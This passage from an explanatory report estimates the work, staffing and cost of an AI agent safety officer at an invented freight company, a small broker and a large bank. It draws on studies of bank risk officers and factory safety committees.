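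These results may conflict less than they seem to. Balasubramanyan and colleagues point out that Ellul and Yerramilli defined a chief risk officer so broadly that every bank in their sample had one by 2008, though the officers still differed in power and pay. The Dodd-Frank study instead measured whether a bank had an officer at all, and a bank that appoints one only because the law requires it may not give that person much power. Most likely, the title does little by itself and a strong officer may help, but no one has tested this by randomly giving some officers more power.

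Applying any of this to agents requires further extrapolation. These studies mostly measured banks' share prices or investments, and banks take risks deliberately to earn money, whereas a freight company gains nothing from paying the wrong carrier. The warning about other managers relaxing probably still applies, because an agent's owner may stop reading its logs once the company has hired a safety officer.

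### What experiments in factories found

Factory safety is closer to the officer's work, and researchers have run experiments on it. In *Multinational enforcement of labor law*, Boudreau (2020) studied 84 garment factories in Bangladesh. At 41 of them, chosen at random, clothing companies that bought from the factories enforced a legal requirement for a safety committee of managers and workers.

Compliance, physical safety and workers' awareness of safety all improved, with no apparent large loss of efficiency. But the gains came from factories that were already well managed. In the badly managed ones, neither compliance nor safety improved, and workers' job satisfaction fell.

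*Collaboration, Workplace Practice Adoption, and Performance* reports a field experiment in which managers and workers collaborated on safety. Accidents became less frequent and less severe. The effect was stronger where managers knew more about safety and where each supervisor oversaw fewer people.

These results are more convincing than the bank studies because they come from random assignment, although they concern people and machinery in very different workplaces. They support keeping responsibility close to the work. An officer can require the head of carrier accounts to review near misses, but the review will do little good if that manager oversees 40 agents and has no time to read about them.

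### The officer's calendar at the invented company

With 300 agents, the invented company has enough work for a full-time officer. The calendar below covers 12 working weeks of 37.5 hours, which is a quarter minus one week of leave.

| How often | Work, with hours each time | Hours each time | Hours per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | Overnight stops and blocked actions (0.5); owners' questions and restart decisions (1) | 1.5 | 90 |
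| Weekly | New agents and changes (4); incidents and near misses (3); reading ordinary output (2); overdue fixes and retests (1) | 10 | 120 |
| Every four weeks | Safety measures and report (10); planted faults (8); unused permissions (6); meetings with owners of high-tier agents (6) | 30 | 90 |
| Quarterly | Checking the register and searching for missing agents (20); stop drills and manual work (16); report to the audit committee (14); suppliers' contracts and contacts (10) | 60 | 60 |
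| When needed | Serious incidents, disputes and training | | 90 |
| Total | | | 450 |

On a hypothetical Tuesday, the officer sees that software blocked three payments overnight to an account not on file. The officer calls the head of carrier accounts, who confirms that a carrier has changed banks, and staff update the record by hand. Later that morning, a reviewer presents test results for a new agent that books warehouse slots. It sometimes books two slots for one truck, so the officer approves it only for drafting bookings. In the afternoon, the officer reads 40 of the email assistant's drafts as a customer would and finds two that set off no alarm but promise delivery dates the company can't guarantee.

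The 90 unplanned hours matter because a single bad incident can take a week. If the calendar were full, the officer would have to cancel drills and planted faults to deal with it, and nobody would notice the gap until something failed. A CISO who gave the job one day a week would have 90 hours a quarter, just enough for the daily work.

### Skills, staff and cost

Employers want different backgrounds. The audit group's advertisement on Teal lists a graduate degree in a quantitative field and at least four years of building AI models and products. Citi wants at least ten years of related experience and a background in auditing AI systems, according to Hirebase's *Artificial Intelligence Risk and Control Controls Officer*.

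A freight company doesn't train models, so experience building them matters less there. The officer needs to be able to read a log, understand what a credential allows, and know enough statistics to see that a month without incidents doesn't prove the agents are safe. Knowing how carriers get paid may be just as valuable. The company could test candidates by giving them the records of a double payment and asking what they would stop first and what evidence they would need before restarting it.

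One person can't also do all the testing. If the invented company adds 60 agents a year, in the same mix of risk tiers as its existing fleet, first reviews take 460 hours, at one hour for each low-tier agent, eight for each medium and 60 for each high. If every agent also changes model once a year, the shorter retests add 825 hours. Other changes and agents returning from suspension add another 500, for a total of 1,785 hours a year.

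| Work | Hours per year | Full-time jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Officer | 1,800 | 1.0 |
| Reviews and retests | 1,785 | 1.0 |
| Engineer for logs, limits and automatic tests | 1,800 | 1.0 |
| Approval of the riskiest 2,000 actions every four weeks | 1,300 | 0.7 |
| Total | 6,685 | 3.7 |

This leaves out on-call cover at night. In the first year the company would need two reviewers, because all 300 agents need a first review. The reviewers and approvers can be existing staff who spend part of their time on this. *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025) found that many companies first give the work to existing employees and hire senior managers later.

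At an assumed $150,000 per full-time job, the team costs about $555,000 a year, or $1,850 per agent. Senior specialists could cost more, since Coker reports that deputy CISOs at large businesses earn $350,000 on average. The invented company should compare the team's cost with the losses it is likely to prevent. If the agents save the company less than $555,000 a year, it should run fewer of them.

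Privacy teams offer a rough comparison for size. In a survey of more than 1,800 privacy professionals, ISACA, a professional association, found that the median privacy team has five people, down from eight a year earlier. An agent safety team of about four would therefore not be unusual, but it might face the same cuts.

### A 30-person firm with ten agents

A small firm can't give anyone this job full time, and it doesn't need to. Suppose a 30-person freight broker has ten agents, mostly rented, and one of them pays carriers. The operations manager can act as the officer for about two hours a week:

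- one hour a week reading what the agents produced and what software blocked;
- two hours every four weeks testing an alarm and removing unused permissions;
- four hours a quarter restoring a backup, practising a stop and comparing the list of agents with the firm's bills.

That comes to 22 hours over 12 weeks. The firm also has an advantage over larger companies, because a person can approve every payment. If it makes payments in proportion to its staff, it has about four a day. Checking them at three minutes each takes 12 minutes and is unlikely to tire anyone out. Under the invented company's scoring, this approval moves the payment agent from the high tier to the medium tier and cuts its first review from 60 hours to eight.

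The firm makes too few payments to use an error budget. At about 1,000 payments a year, a year without an error shows only that the error rate is probably below 0.3%. The firm should investigate each wrong payment instead.

In a small company, it is harder to find someone independent to check the agents. If the operations manager set up the payment agent, another director or the firm's outside accountant should check the agent's limits every quarter. A second employee also needs to know how to stop each agent.

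BSI, which sells certification, reports that informal and decentralised oversight is more common while companies are still experimenting with AI. Such oversight is reasonable for agents that only write drafts, but an agent that can empty the firm's bank account needs a hard limit from its first day, however small the firm is.

### A bank with thousands of agents

A hypothetical bank with 6,000 agents has 20 times as many as the freight company. If the mix of risk tiers and the rate of change are the same, its reviews and retests take 35,700 hours a year, or the work of about 20 people. Even brief questions would be too much for one officer, because ten minutes of advice per agent adds up to 1,000 hours. If owners ask for that much every quarter, answering them takes more than two people's full working time.

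The bank therefore needs an officer in each division and a central office that sets common tiers, limits and definitions of a breach. Without common definitions, the mortgage division might report 12 breaches and the card division 200 when both had the same problems. The central office also looks for faults that affect more than one division. If one model runs the same share of agents at the bank as at the freight company, a bad update to that model could affect 800 of them.

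Banks already separate the people who run a business from the risk staff who challenge them and the auditors who check both. Oversight of AI agents fits into that structure, provided that a division head needs the central office's agreement to cut the pay of the division's safety officer or remove them.

At this size, the bank has to automate most of the officer's scheduled work, including register updates and retests. People deal with the exceptions, and the central office spends more time checking that the automation works. Even if only 1% of the 6,000 register entries are wrong, 60 agents have the wrong owner, permissions or limits.

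### What every company has to keep

Some of the safety officer's duties remain even at a firm with a single agent that can spend money or delete records. A company can buy or automate much of the work, but its own people have to make certain decisions.

| Duty | What the company can buy or automate | What its own people must do |
|---|---|---|
| Know which agents exist | Searches of credentials, bills and network traffic | Name an owner and a purpose for each agent |
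| Limit money, deletions and access to data | Caps and blocks in the bank's or supplier's software | Choose the limits and check that they work |
| Test before use and after changes | Saved tests; outside testers | Decide which failures are unacceptable |
| Notice trouble | Log storage, alerts and night monitoring | Read some ordinary output |
| Stop agents | A script, or a contractor who may suspend them | Give at least two employees the power to stop them, and decide on restarts |
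| Recover | Backups under a separate account | Restore one regularly and practise the manual work |
| Tell the people affected | Legal advice | Decide what to tell them and when |

The supplier of an agent is a poor choice as its only tester, because it could lose the sale over a bad result. A monitoring contractor that gets complaints about false alarms but faces no penalty for missed faults may gradually make its alerts less sensitive, so the company should test the contractor by planting faults without warning.

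Outsourcing the work doesn't transfer the responsibility. As Joe Atkinson, global chief AI officer at the consultancy PwC, told Kell, "'The agent made me do it' is not going to be a defense". A company that can't find two employees to stop an agent, or anyone willing to answer for it, should limit that agent to writing drafts.
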